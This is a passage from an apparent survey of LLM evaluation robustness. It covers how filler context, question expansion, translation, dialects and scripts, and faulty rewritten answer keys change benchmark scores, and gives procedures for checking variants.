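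Let $c_{i0}$ be the probability that the model answers item $i$ correctly without filler, and $c_{ij}$ the probability with context $j$. The average change for the item over $M$ contexts is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} c_{ij} - c_{i0}$$

Instability is the average size of this change, regardless of direction:

$$\text{Instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the items that suffer most. If $W$ is the tenth of the items with the lowest $\Delta_i$, then

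$$\text{Worst-tail degradation} = -\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} \Delta_i$$

Suppose filler lowers a model's chance of success from 90% to 40% on five items out of 100, raises it from 40% to 90% on five others, and doesn't affect the rest. Accuracy stays the same, but instability is 5 points and worst-tail degradation is 25 points. Zhang and colleagues subtract an estimate of what random sampling alone would add to each measure.

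Their results on GPQA, in percentage points, include the highest value of each measure:

| Model | Original score | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.3 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.0 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 54.5 | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
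| Mistral-Large-3 | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.4 | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-5.5 was the most stable of the models that ran without reasoning. Across the four benchmarks, its accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points, its instability was at most 4.9, and its worst-tail degradation was at most 12.2.

Grok's results on MMLU-Pro fit the title's idea of a stable average hiding changes better than Gemini's do. Grok's accuracy rose by 0.1 points, while its instability was 5.4 and the worst tenth of the items lost 21.4 points on average. Gemini's instability was 13.6, but its accuracy also rose by 8.5 points. Before the noise correction, gains on some items added about 12.5 points to Gemini's accuracy and losses on others took away about 4. Mistral's worst-tail degradation of 53.2 on GPQA is severe, but the worst tenth of GPQA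 is only 19 questions. The degradation was similar on MMLU-Pro (47.3) and SimpleQA (51.6), which have more questions.

Instability can also understate the effect of individual contexts. If five contexts make an item much easier and five make it much harder, $\Delta_i$ is close to zero, so the item looks stable.

### Which items change

The affected items differ from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Of the items among the most damaged for at least one of the two models, 9% were among the most damaged for both, against 5% by chance. Noise doesn't explain this, because when Zhang and colleagues split each model's responses into random halves, the average correlation between the changes in the two halves was 0.73. An evaluator therefore can't assume that items that are fragile for one model will be fragile for another.

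Ambiguous questions were no more likely to change than clear ones, according to three judge models. Questions on which the model was already uncertain changed somewhat more (a correlation of 0.21), in either direction.

GPT-5.5 also classified the errors behind GPT-5.4's larger changes. On MMLU-Pro, 61.6% of the new errors were mistakes in calculation. In one example, GPT-5.4 had to compute 22 / 2 + 9. Without filler, it first chose 19, then worked through the sum and corrected its answer to 20. With filler, it chose 19 and then wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. The prompt called for an answer with a brief explanation, so a model without reasoning often chooses an option before calculating. Some of the instability may come from this format.

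### Context type, context length and reasoning effort

Pseudo-words are unlike anything a user would send, so Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA with random tokens, webpages and a conversation of 20 unrelated questions and answers. All caused instability, and the conversation caused the most. Pseudo-words produced the highest worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro but the lowest on SimpleQA. The same items tended to change under different types of context, but the correlation was weak, averaging 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA.

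The length results cast doubt on length as the main cause of instability. Just ten tokens of pseudo-words caused noticeable instability on MMLU-Pro. Worst-tail degradation kept growing up to 10,000 tokens for GPT-5.4 but levelled off after 100 for GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.4, long contexts also affected different items from short ones, rather than only affecting the same items more strongly. Its changes with 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those at 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those at 10,000.

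The version without filler had no extra message before the question, so some of the effect could come from adding a message rather than from its length. Comparing a short, harmless message with 10,000 tokens of filler would separate the two.

Reasoning considerably reduced both instability and worst-tail degradation. On MMLU-Pro, both fell sharply when GPT-5.4 went from no reasoning to low effort, but worst-tail degradation fell no further between medium and high effort. At high effort, most of the calculation errors disappeared, but the model still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. On SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, worst-tail degradation fell only from 11.8 to 7.6. The GPQA table covers models answering without reasoning,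 so its figures would probably be lower for the same models with reasoning turned on.

Instruction tuning may make models less stable. In a simpler test on MMLU with 1,000 tokens of context, worst-tail degradation was 24.5 for the base version of Gemma 4 12B and 40.7 for the instruction-tuned version. For Qwen3.5-9B, it rose from 13.7 to 21.3. Both models were more accurate after instruction tuning.

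### Filler shortens reasoning

Reasoning helps, but filler can make a model do less of it. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) adds a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before 400 olympiad mathematics problems and the GPQA questions.

| Model | Accuracy on olympiad problems | Reasoning tokens on olympiad problems | Accuracy on GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 → 67.8 | 28,771 → 16,415 | 85.1 → 82.1 |
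| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 → 67.0 | 9,240 → 6,252 | 84.1 → 82.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 → 64.0 | 24,180 → 11,876 | 78.3 → 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 → 80.3 | 23,090 → 19,879 | 89.6 → 89.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 → 70.8 | 29,615 → 23,380 | 81.6 → 78.0 |

The plays did not seem to confuse the models. In the traces that Rodionov and colleagues read, Qwen3-32B briefly noted that the text was irrelevant and continued. It reached its first candidate answer only slightly sooner. The traces were shorter mostly because the model wrote less after that answer, when it would normally have checked its work.

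Another experiment gives good evidence that the filler itself suppresses checking. The researchers took existing reasoning traces, cut off the last 64 tokens and let the model write 64 new ones. The model finished reasoning in 21% of cases when the prompt contained only the problem. When 16,000 tokens of filler came before the same problem and partial reasoning, it finished in 46% of cases and wrote "wait" about half as often.

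But shorter reasoning may not account for the whole loss. Training a small Olmo model on examples with irrelevant text almost fully restored the length of its reasoning. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems still fell from 96.1% to 93.8% with 32,000 tokens of filler. Before the training, it had fallen from 94.5% to 91.4%.

The 20.7-point drop for gpt-oss-120b on GPQA is much larger than the 2.1 points that Zhang and colleagues found for the same model and benchmark. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues used the lowest reasoning effort, at which the model scored only 63.4% without the filler and did little reasoning that the filler could reduce. The studies also differed in the type of filler and in whether it was placed in the same message as the question or in a separate one.

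Yet when Zhang and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b at high effort on MMLU-Pro, filler shortened its reasoning by about a fifth but lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. MMLU-Pro questions may need less checking. On the olympiad problems, Rodionov and colleagues found the losses concentrated on the medium and hard ones. An evaluator who tests the effect of length only on easy questions could therefore miss most of the harm.

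### Expanding and compressing the question

Naturally long questions may be harder for reasons unrelated to their length, so an evaluator needs long and short versions of the same question. *Can LLMs Solve Longer Math Word Problems Better?* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4-turbo to expand GSM8K problems in four rounds, keeping the conditions, their order and the answer. The average length grew from 77 to 386 tokens. Accuracy fell by 15.3 points on average across four commercial models and four prompting methods. With a standard step-by-step prompt, Claude 3 Opus dropped from 94.1% to 81.0%, and GPT-4o mini from 93.4% to 77.9%.

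Faulty rewrites could explain some of the drop. People who checked a sample judged 94.5% of the expanded problems acceptable. If the other 5.5% were all unanswerable, they would account for about a third of the loss. The share of faulty problems may be higher in the last round, because each round rewrote the previous round's output and so kept its errors. The original and expanded sets also differ, because automatic filters reduced the 1,319 original problems to 1,068 by the fourth round. An evaluator should compare accuracy only on the problems that survived filtering.

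Listing the known conditions before solving the problem raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the longest versions from 64.4% to 69.8%. This suggests that part of the difficulty is picking out the facts, which were still in the text but surrounded by more words.

There is less evidence on compression. Apart from Hu and colleagues' results on compressed speech, the closest test is by Du and colleagues, who had the model copy out the relevant facts and then answer from this shorter prompt. With 26,250 tokens of filler, Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method removes irrelevant text rather than words from the problem itself, so it shows the benefit of a shorter input when nothing important is missing. It also depends on accurate copying, because the model must answer without any fact it failed to copy.

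## Changing the language or dialect

Translating a question replaces nearly every word in it, so a translated test measures more than how well a model handles new wording. The model also has to know the other language, the translation has to be correct, and the question has to make sense to people who speak that language. Evaluators can also make smaller changes, such as translating part of a question, mixing languages, changing the alphabet or using another variety of English.

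### The operations

The earlier question about the planets could take any of these forms:

| Operation | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the whole item | Welcher dieser Planeten ist der Sonne am nächsten? (A) Venus (B) Merkur ... | Ability to do the task in German |
| Translate only the question | Welcher dieser Planeten ist der Sonne am nächsten? (A) Venus (B) Mercury ... | Ability to connect a German question with English options |
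| Translate only the options | Which of these planets is closest to the Sun? (A) Venus (B) Merkur ... | The same connection in the other direction |
| Mix languages in a sentence | Which of these Planeten is closest to the Sonne? | Ability to follow bilingual writing |
| Transliterate | Kakaya iz etikh planet blizhe vsego k Solntsu? (Russian in Latin letters) | Knowledge of a language in an unusual script |
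| Rewrite in a dialect | Which o these planets is closest tae the Sun? (Scots spelling) | Tolerance of regional vocabulary, grammar and spelling |
| Rewrite as second-language English | Which from these planets is most near to Sun? | Tolerance of learners' grammar |

Partial translation can expose a preference for one language. In *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models on MMLU questions in English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 68.6% when the question and the four options appeared in a random mixture of the five languages. The models did worst when only the correct option was translated. When only a wrong option was translated, they did better than on the English original, because they tended to avoid the translated option.

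Chua and colleagues conclude that models struggle to use knowledge learned in one language to answer in another. But part of GPT-4's drop could occur because the model avoids options that aren't in English. If the question and its four options are in five different languages, including English, the only English option is a wrong one in three items out of five. Evaluators who want to test knowledge should therefore keep all the options in the same language.

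The effect of mixing languages within a text depends on which language the text is mainly written in. *Lost in the Mix* (2025) reports that adding Arabic, Chinese, French or German words to English text lowered models' comprehension, while adding English words to text in other languages often improved it. An evaluator who adds English words to Hindi questions should compare the results with both the Hindi and the English versions, because a comparison with English alone could show a loss even if the added words helped.

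### Scripts, dialects and typos outside English

Many people type Hindi, Bangla or Nepali in Latin letters. *Script Gap* (2025) compares how models handle medical messages in Indian languages written in native script and in Latin letters. On real messages in Kannada and Telugu, some models lost 20 to 30 points when the text was in Latin letters. The script may not explain the whole loss, because real messages in Latin letters may also differ in content or contain more typing errors. On HealthBench, where the same messages were written in both scripts, five models lost an average of 5.4 points.

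Transliteration can also discard information. Bangla, for example, has two "t" letters that people usually write with the same Latin letter. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026) tested seven models on Bangla dialects and found that native script gave better results in all 19 combinations of model and set-up. Gemini's score on chrF++, which measures character overlap with a reference text, was 62.1 with native script and 57.8 with Latin letters. The researchers then used fixed rules to convert the Latin text back into Bangla script. The average character error rate was 14% to 21%, and Gemini's score fell further, to 55.6. The Latin version had evidently lost distinctions that the rules could not restore, so some of the drop with Latin letters may come from missing information rather than the unfamiliar script.

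*Trans-EnV* (2025) automatically rewrites six benchmarks into 18 English dialects and 20 varieties of second-language English. The seven models it tested had notable weaknesses, especially with second-language English. Such rewrites can change the correct answer as well as the style. "Half six" means 6:30 in Britain, but a German speaker may use it for 5:30, because that is what the equivalent German phrase means.

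Automatic rewrites may also imitate real speech poorly. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman and Demeester (2026) note that most tests of this dialect use synthetic, stylised or out-of-context text. They instead took 100 segments from recorded conversations and asked models to identify features of the dialect. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning did best, with an F1 score of 0.91 out of 1. This shows that the model can recognise the dialect, but not that it answers questions in it as accurately as in standard English.

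Zhao and colleagues found that typos harmed models' performance less in widely used languages with Latin script than in languages with less training data or other scripts. Gemma 3, for example, performed worse with typos across all the languages combined, but not on average in English. Robustness results from English are therefore a poor guide to other languages.

### Why a lower score in translation is hard to interpret

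A reworded English question requires the same knowledge as the original and should get the same answer, but a translated question also requires knowledge of another language. A lower score on the translation may therefore only mean that the model is less capable in that language. The lower score could also result from a translation error, a question that depends on one country's culture, or a scorer designed for English answers.

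These causes are easy to confuse, as the history of MGSM shows. The 2022 benchmark consists of 250 GSM8K problems translated by professionals into ten languages. Because the answers are numbers, researchers have often used it to compare models' reasoning across languages. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English but only 80.0% in French, which is odd for a language with so much training data.

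Much of the gap came from the scorer. French and German writers often use a full stop to separate thousands, so GPT-5 might correctly write 2,000 as "2.000". The scorer treated the full stop as a decimal point and read the answer as 2. In Bengali, Gemma 3 27B often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals, which the scorer did not convert before comparing them with the answer key.

The translations also had errors. The German version of one problem asked how many girls *were* in the Girl Scouts, when the English asked how many were not. In another, "5 less" became "5 times less". Peter and colleagues improved the scorer and corrected the questions. The table shows how far each model's score in another language was below its English score:

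| Set-up | GPT-5, French | Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | GPT-OSS 20B, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions and scorer | 17.6 points | 53.2 points | 22.0 points |
| Improved scorer | 7.6 points | 12.0 points | 21.2 points |
| Improved scorer and corrected questions | 1.2 points | 8.8 points | 18.4 points |

The corrections nearly closed GPT-5's gap in French but made little difference to GPT-OSS 20B's gap in Swahili, which probably reflects the model's real weakness in that language.

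The last row may understate the gaps. Peter and colleagues looked for faulty questions among those that most strong models failed, then retranslated or reworded them until models could solve them. Retranslating a question until models solve it raises scores even if the earlier translation was correct. They also revised 22 of the English questions, and the strongest models now score close to 100%, which makes any gap hard to detect. The improvement from the scorer has none of these problems because it did not involve choosing or changing questions.

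### How much translation errors matter

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied a larger collection called EU20, which contains DeepL translations of five English benchmarks into 20 European languages. The errors they found changed questions in several ways:

- In a French MMLU item about morality, "Wrong" became "Faux", which suggests a false statement rather than a bad act.
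- A Danish science question asked about stopping time instead of stopping distance.
- A Slovenian mathematics problem changed feet to metres, which made the stored answer wrong.

They also used language models to mark errors in 651 translated items and compared the marks with the answers of eight models. After allowing for whether a model had solved the English original and for oddities in the English text, they found that a translation error went with a 5.6- to 7.5-point lower chance of a correct answer. The range comes from using four different models to mark the errors. To estimate the effect on a whole benchmark, they multiplied the size of the drop by the share of answers that involved a faulty translation:

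$$\text{overall loss} \approx 0.63 \times 6.76 \approx 4.3 \text{ points}$$

These figures use errors marked by GPT-5.2, whose marks matched a human translator's only moderately well (an F1 score of 0.55). Missed errors and false alarms would tend to make the estimated drop too small. But questions that are hard to translate may also be hard to answer in the other language, which would make the drop look too large. Removing the estimated effect of the errors barely changed the models' rankings, so translation errors are a bigger problem for comparing languages than for comparing models.

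Translations tend to be worse in languages with less training data. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) reports that native speakers had to correct 4.4% of the question templates in Chinese and 7.6% in French, but between 67% and 72% in Amharic, Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Twi. Some of the corrections may have been minor, but an evaluator who doesn't have translations corrected will overstate the performance gap most in the languages where models are already weakest.

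### Recent multilingual benchmarks

*MMLU-ProX*, by Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025), offers 11,829 questions in each of 29 languages. Claude Sonnet 3.7 translated the questions from English, reviewed its own work and revised it, and another model then looked for serious discrepancies. Two professional translators per language checked 280 questions in 15 of the languages. Xuan and colleagues tested 36 models, and these four give an idea of the range (accuracy in %):

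| Model | English | German | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5 | 76.7 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 57.0 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 71.9 | 53.4 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-235B with thinking | 80.7 | 80.4 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 49.3 | 36.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.7 | 59.8 | 55.4 | 49.0 | 31.6 | 28.5 |

DeepSeek-R1 scored almost 22 points higher than Qwen3-235B in Wolof. Both models answered the same questions, so faulty translations can't explain the gap. Other results look more like scoring problems. InternLM3-8B scored 28.9% in Serbian but 0.0% in Czech, although guessing among ten options should get about 10%. GPT-4o scored almost ten points higher in German than in English, which is also hard to explain by how well it knows the two languages.

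Newer models show smaller gaps between English and other languages on easier tasks. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each possible answer so that other software can act on it. Across 13 languages, accuracy was on average 3.5 points lower than in English, with drops of 1.7 points in German, 7.3 in Swahili and 7.8 in Tamil. The size of the drop depended heavily on the base model. In Tamil, the eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7.

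The size of the gap also depended on who had translated the questions. Du, Nguyen and colleagues gave the models the same items in English, in a human translation and in a translation by a language model:

| Test | English | Language model's translation | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 98.8% | 97.7% | 94.1% |
| XNLI (natural language inference) | 91.2% | 87.1% | 81.2% |

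Models scored higher on the language model's translation than on the human one in all 23 combinations of test and language, but only 12 of the differences were statistically significant. Du, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the language model's translations stay closer to the English and are easier for models to follow. This would resemble the way a language model can tidy up a question when paraphrasing it. Errors in the human translations could also produce this pattern, since professional translators make mistakes, as MGSM shows.

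This makes the *MMLU-ProX* gaps harder to interpret. Claude's phrasing may have made the questions easier in languages it translates well, making the gaps too small, while translation mistakes in Wolof or Yoruba may have made the gaps too large.

### Culturally bound questions

A question about American culture still requires knowledge of that culture after it is correctly translated. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 2,850 questions from MMLU and found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions tied to one region, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. They then tested 14 models on a version of MMLU in 42 languages that combined human and machine translations.

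The models scored higher on average on the culturally bound questions than on the neutral ones. This is because most of the culturally bound questions came from the humanities and social sciences, where models tend to do well, while the neutral ones included more science and medicine. In a smaller set with equal numbers of culturally bound and neutral questions, the models did better on the neutral ones. An evaluator should therefore compare the two groups within the same subject.

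Singh and colleagues also report that model rankings changed more on the culturally bound questions. Compared with the ranking on all the labelled questions, there were an average of 5.7 rank changes per language on the culturally bound questions and 3.4 on the neutral ones. But the neutral questions made up 72% of the labelled set, so their ranking would naturally be closer to the overall one. The ranking on the culturally bound questions is also noisier because it used only 792 questions.

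A better test compares translated questions with questions written in the target language. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, did this for 29 models in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. Strong models tend to do well on every test, so similar rankings don't prove that two tests measure the same thing. To account for this, the researchers predicted each model's score on the native test from its size and its reading comprehension in the language. They then added its score on translated MMLU to the prediction and measured the improvement:

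$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{with translated score}} - R^2_{\text{without}}$$

$R^2$ is the share of the variation between models that the prediction explains. Five of their seven comparisons cover the full range of agreement between rankings:

| Native test | Content | Kendall's $\tau$ with translated MMLU | $\Delta R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 0.128 |
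| Exam-ET | Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 0.024 |
| NRK-Quiz | Norwegian culture, geography and current affairs | 0.85 | 0.041 |
| DanishCitizenTest | Danish citizenship and residence exams | 0.82 | 0.009 |
| SwedishFacts | Swedish people and events | 0.51 | 0.035 (not significant) |

Translated MMLU was most useful as a substitute for Skolprov, which covers similar academic subjects. The improvement for the Estonian exams was small partly because size and reading comprehension already explained 95% of the variation. For the Danish citizenship test, the rankings agreed well, but the translated score added almost nothing to the prediction. Agreement was weakest for SwedishFacts, possibly in part because it was the only test with open answers.

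Results for Chinese also favour native questions. According to *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025), scores on CMMLU, a test written in Chinese, had a correlation of 0.68 with human preferences between models, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for two translations of MMLU. But ARC, a science test, and MGSM, a mathematics test, had high correlations in all the languages studied, so translation seems to work better for these subjects, where the facts are the same everywhere.

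### Separating the causes

An evaluator who finds a lower score in another language can check the possible causes in order of cost.

1. Read a sample of the responses that the scorer marked wrong. If the scorer misreads local numerals, separators or answer phrases, fix it and rescore the saved responses. This doesn't require running the model again.

2. Translate the questions back into English with a different system, and compare negations, numbers, units and comparisons with the original. This would catch the missing "not" in MGSM, but "Faux" might come back as "Wrong" and look correct. The method is also least reliable where it is needed most. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), leading open models scored above 88 for translation quality in high-resource languages but below 50 in low-resource ones.

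3. Ask two native speakers to review a random sample, along with every question that the back-translation flagged. They should work out the answer themselves and check it against the key, because a fluent translation can still ask the wrong question. The sample has to include questions that models answered correctly. One German MGSM problem said Thursday instead of Tuesday, and most models guessed what it meant. If the reviewers reject 30 of 200 random questions, the estimated share of faulty questions is 15%, give or take about five points. The evaluator can then recalculate the gap on the random questions that passed.

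4. Compare the gap on culturally neutral and culturally bound questions within each subject. A gap that appears only on the culturally bound ones suggests missing local knowledge, or an answer key that fits only one country.

5. Test the same models on questions written in the target language. If a model ranks much lower there than on the translated test, the translations are probably hiding a weakness in the language or in local knowledge.

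If a model still scores lower in a language when the questions are correct and neutral and the scorer works, that is good evidence that the model is weaker in that language. The evidence is stronger if models' scores differ widely on the same translations.

### Whether scores should be equal

Equal accuracy in every language is a sensible goal for mathematics problems. The calculation is the same in Swahili as in English, and lower accuracy in Swahili means a worse service for people who use it.

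The same argument applies to some questions about a single country. MMLU's moral scenarios ask about moral standards in the United States, so the correct answer does not depend on the language of the question. People in Kenya may have good reasons to ask about American law or customs, and a model that answers correctly in English should also do so in Swahili.

Translating a question can change its correct answer if the question doesn't name a country. An American test might ask, "At what age may a person legally buy alcohol?" and list 21 as the answer. A German reader would expect 16 for beer and 18 for spirits. If the answer key still lists 21 after translation, the scoring will favour a model that gives German users the American answer over one that adapts. Equal scores on the English and German versions would then suggest that the model is failing to adapt.

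An evaluator who translates a question about US law into German can add "in the United States", which keeps the answer the same but makes the question less relevant to most German users. The evaluator can instead ask about German law and change the answer key. This changes the question's meaning and possibly its difficulty, so a difference in score can no longer be attributed to the language alone.

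Neither solution makes American questions a good test of local knowledge. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic evaluation, questions whether American school science tests suit Icelandic, even when translated by humans, since nobody would give them to Icelandic pupils without adapting them. Questions written in Iceland would be more relevant, but they can't be used to compare languages directly. A model that scores 70% on an Icelandic history test and 80% on a Danish one may know more about Denmark, or the Danish test may be easier.

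## Keeping the answer key and the scoring valid

Rewriting a benchmark input can lower a model's score even when the model makes no mistake. The rewrite may change the correct answer, which makes the stored answer key wrong, or the model may give the correct answer in a form that the scorer does not accept.

### Rewrites that change the correct answer

A few added words can change the meaning of a question. To counter benchmark contamination, researchers tested a rewriting method that added "In the United States" to a question about the voting age. If the stored answer is 18, it remains correct. But if the question came from an Austrian civics test, the stored answer would be 16, and the scorer would reject 18, the correct answer to the new question. Even with a stored answer of 18, the new question may be easier than the old one, because the model no longer has to guess the country.

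Adding a "not" can have the same effect. Otmakhova and colleagues give an example from GSM8K about a class of 12 boys and 12 girls. In the original, a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on varsity (a school sports team), and the question is how many students are not. Seven are on the team, so the answer is 17. In the modified version, a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are *not* on varsity, so the answer is 7.

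Reordering the options doesn't change the question, but it can change the letter of the correct option. If an evaluator shuffles four options at random and forgets to update the key, a model with a true accuracy of 90% will score about 25%, the same as guessing. An error that large is much easier to notice than a key that is wrong for a few items in a hundred.

Suppose a model answers 90% of the variants correctly, but the rewrite has changed the correct answer to 5% of them and nobody has updated the key. The scorer rejects the model's correct responses to those 5%, so the measured accuracy is

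$$0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.855$$

The evaluator sees a 4.5-point drop that has nothing to do with brittleness. Many of the drops researchers have reported for paraphrases and light typos are no larger.

More generally, let $a$ be the true accuracy, $e$ the share of variants with an outdated key, and $g$ the share of those variants on which the model's response happens to match the old answer. Then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = (1 - e)\,a + e\,g$$

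The example assumes that $g$ is zero. With four options, a model that is right 90% of the time would pick the old answer about 3% of the time, which adds less than 0.2 points.

$g$ matters more when a model overlooks the change because it reads carelessly or has memorised the original. If it gives the old answer to 90% of the changed variants, its measured accuracy is 90%. Under the faulty key, it would then score 4.5 points higher than an equally accurate model that read every question properly.

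### How often rewrites go wrong

Evaluators rarely know $e$, but some have measured how often their rewrites fail. Mizrahi and colleagues had a team member check every instruction that GPT-3.5-Turbo had paraphrased. The paraphrases were correct in 2,186 of 2,429 cases (90.0%) for LMENTRY and 2,209 of 2,615 (84.5%) for BIG-bench Hard. No method of paraphrasing was reliably the best. Having the model describe the task before writing new instructions produced correct paraphrases 96% of the time on LMENTRY but only 81% on BIG-bench Hard.

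These figures are for instructions, which may be faulty because they are incoherent rather than because their answers have changed. But if questions were faulty at the same rates, and each faulty one meant one fewer correct answer, a model with 90% accuracy would appear to lose 9 to 14 points.

The results for Brittlebench look much better. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge 2,400 questions altered by typos, deleted stopwords, merged words or split words. It flagged only five in which the change had affected information needed for the answer, leaving 99.8% intact. The five failures involved logical or mathematical wording, such as a split "greater than" or a missing "of" or "to". For example, deleting "to" from "the price rose to 20 dollars" makes it unclear whether 20 is the new price or the increase.

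GPT-5's 99.8% may be too high. Three experts also labelled a smaller sample, and their labels agreed in 89.2% of cases. Two experts can disagree about a case only if one of them thinks the change did damage, so the experts must have flagged at least several percent of the cases on average, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5. The sample may have included some deliberately broken questions, as the separate sample of paraphrases did, which would explain the difference. Otherwise, the real failure rate could be around 5%, enough to account for most of Claude Opus 4.5's loss from typos.

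The experts rated the quality of paraphrases on a five-point scale, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. This is weaker evidence that the answer key is still valid, because a fluent paraphrase that adds "In the United States" might still get a 4 even if the addition changes the correct answer.

Measures of textual similarity can't replace these checks. Li, Hu and colleagues built *PertEval*, a toolkit for rewriting multiple-choice questions, and found that the number of edited characters had no clear relation to whether a rewrite still tested the same knowledge. Even a small edit can change the answer, as in the varsity problem, where one added word changes it from 17 to 7.

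### A checking procedure

An evaluator can combine cheap automatic checks with human ones.

1. Compare the critical parts of the two versions automatically. A program can list the numbers, units, negations, comparisons, places and dates in each and flag any variant in which one has changed, disappeared or appeared. Looking for additions is what catches "In the United States". Some flags will be false alarms, such as "40" written as "forty", so they call for a closer look rather than immediate rejection.

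2. Ask an LLM judge about the answer. The judge sees both versions and the stored answer, and decides whether that answer is still correct and whether the rewrite has added or removed anything that matters. The judge should be a model that neither wrote the variants nor takes the test. The evaluator can estimate its reliability by mixing in 50 variants broken on purpose. If it misses ten of them, it will probably miss about a fifth of similar faults elsewhere.

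3. Have people answer a sample of the variants without seeing the originals or the key. They should be able to reply that a question has no clear answer. The sample should include the variants that the filter or the judge flagged and a random selection of those that passed both. For questions that require rare expertise, the reviewers may have to compare the two versions instead.

4. Estimate how many faults remain. If people find none in a random sample of $n$ variants, the true share is probably below $3/n$ (with 95% confidence). A clean sample of 300 therefore puts the limit at about 1%, while a clean sample of 50 still allows 6%, which is too high for a study that hopes to detect a two-point drop.

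5. Remove each rejected variant together with its original, and report how many went. The decision must not depend on whether the tested models got the variant right, because that would hide real brittleness.

Suppose that rewriting changes the correct answer in 50 of 1,000 variants. The filter and the judge catch 40 of these and also reject 48 sound variants. Of the 912 variants left, 10 (1.1%) are faulty. For a model with 90% accuracy, the false drop in measured accuracy shrinks from 4.5 points to 1.0.

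### Answer keys that change with the question

For some transformations, the answer is supposed to change, and the evaluator needs a reliable way to find the new one.

**Reordered options** are the easiest case, because a program can calculate the new letter. Li and colleagues reverse the order of the options, so with $n$ options, the correct one moves from position $k$ to position $n + 1 - k$. They also replace the labels A, B, C and D with U, V, W and X. In the planet question, Mercury moves from B to C after the reversal and becomes W after the relabelling. However, options such as "Both A and B" refer to other options by letter, so an evaluator has to rewrite them or leave those items out.

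Another of their transformations has the model judge each option separately. The answer key then has one judgement per option, and a model that accepts a wrong option along with the correct one gets no credit. With all six of their transformations combined, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy on four MMLU subjects fell from 81.3% to 59.2%, while the share of responses that included both the correct option and at least one wrong one rose from 12% to 21.7%. Nearly half of the drop may therefore come from choosing too many options, which would matter less to a user who can rule out the wrong ones.

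In one of two checks on their rewrites, Li and colleagues had eight people rate a small sample for whether the knowledge tested, the reasoning and the answer had stayed the same. Average ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5, the level the researchers regard as borderline, but all four groups of raters gave college mathematics less than 4.

Next, they took questions that all their models had answered correctly and tested GPT-4-turbo on the rewritten versions. Paraphrasing and reversing the options lowered its accuracy by less than one point on average. Putting the options before the question, with the wording unchanged, lowered it by 5.7 points, and by 11.5 in world history. A model can therefore fail a valid variant because it is brittle. This test is useful for finding variants that people should check, but it can't show whether the answer key is right.

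No simple rule gives the new answer when an edit changes the meaning of a sentence, so people relabel these examples. Otmakhova and colleagues found that adding a negation changed the correct label for 53% of the sentiment examples, 49% of the pronoun problems and 41% of the dialogues tested for contradictions. A program that reversed every label would have been wrong about half the time. Swapping two people in a sentence changed the answer to 82% of the pronoun problems.

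Their annotators agreed only moderately on the new labels. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.34 to 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the new answer keys are therefore somewhat uncertain.

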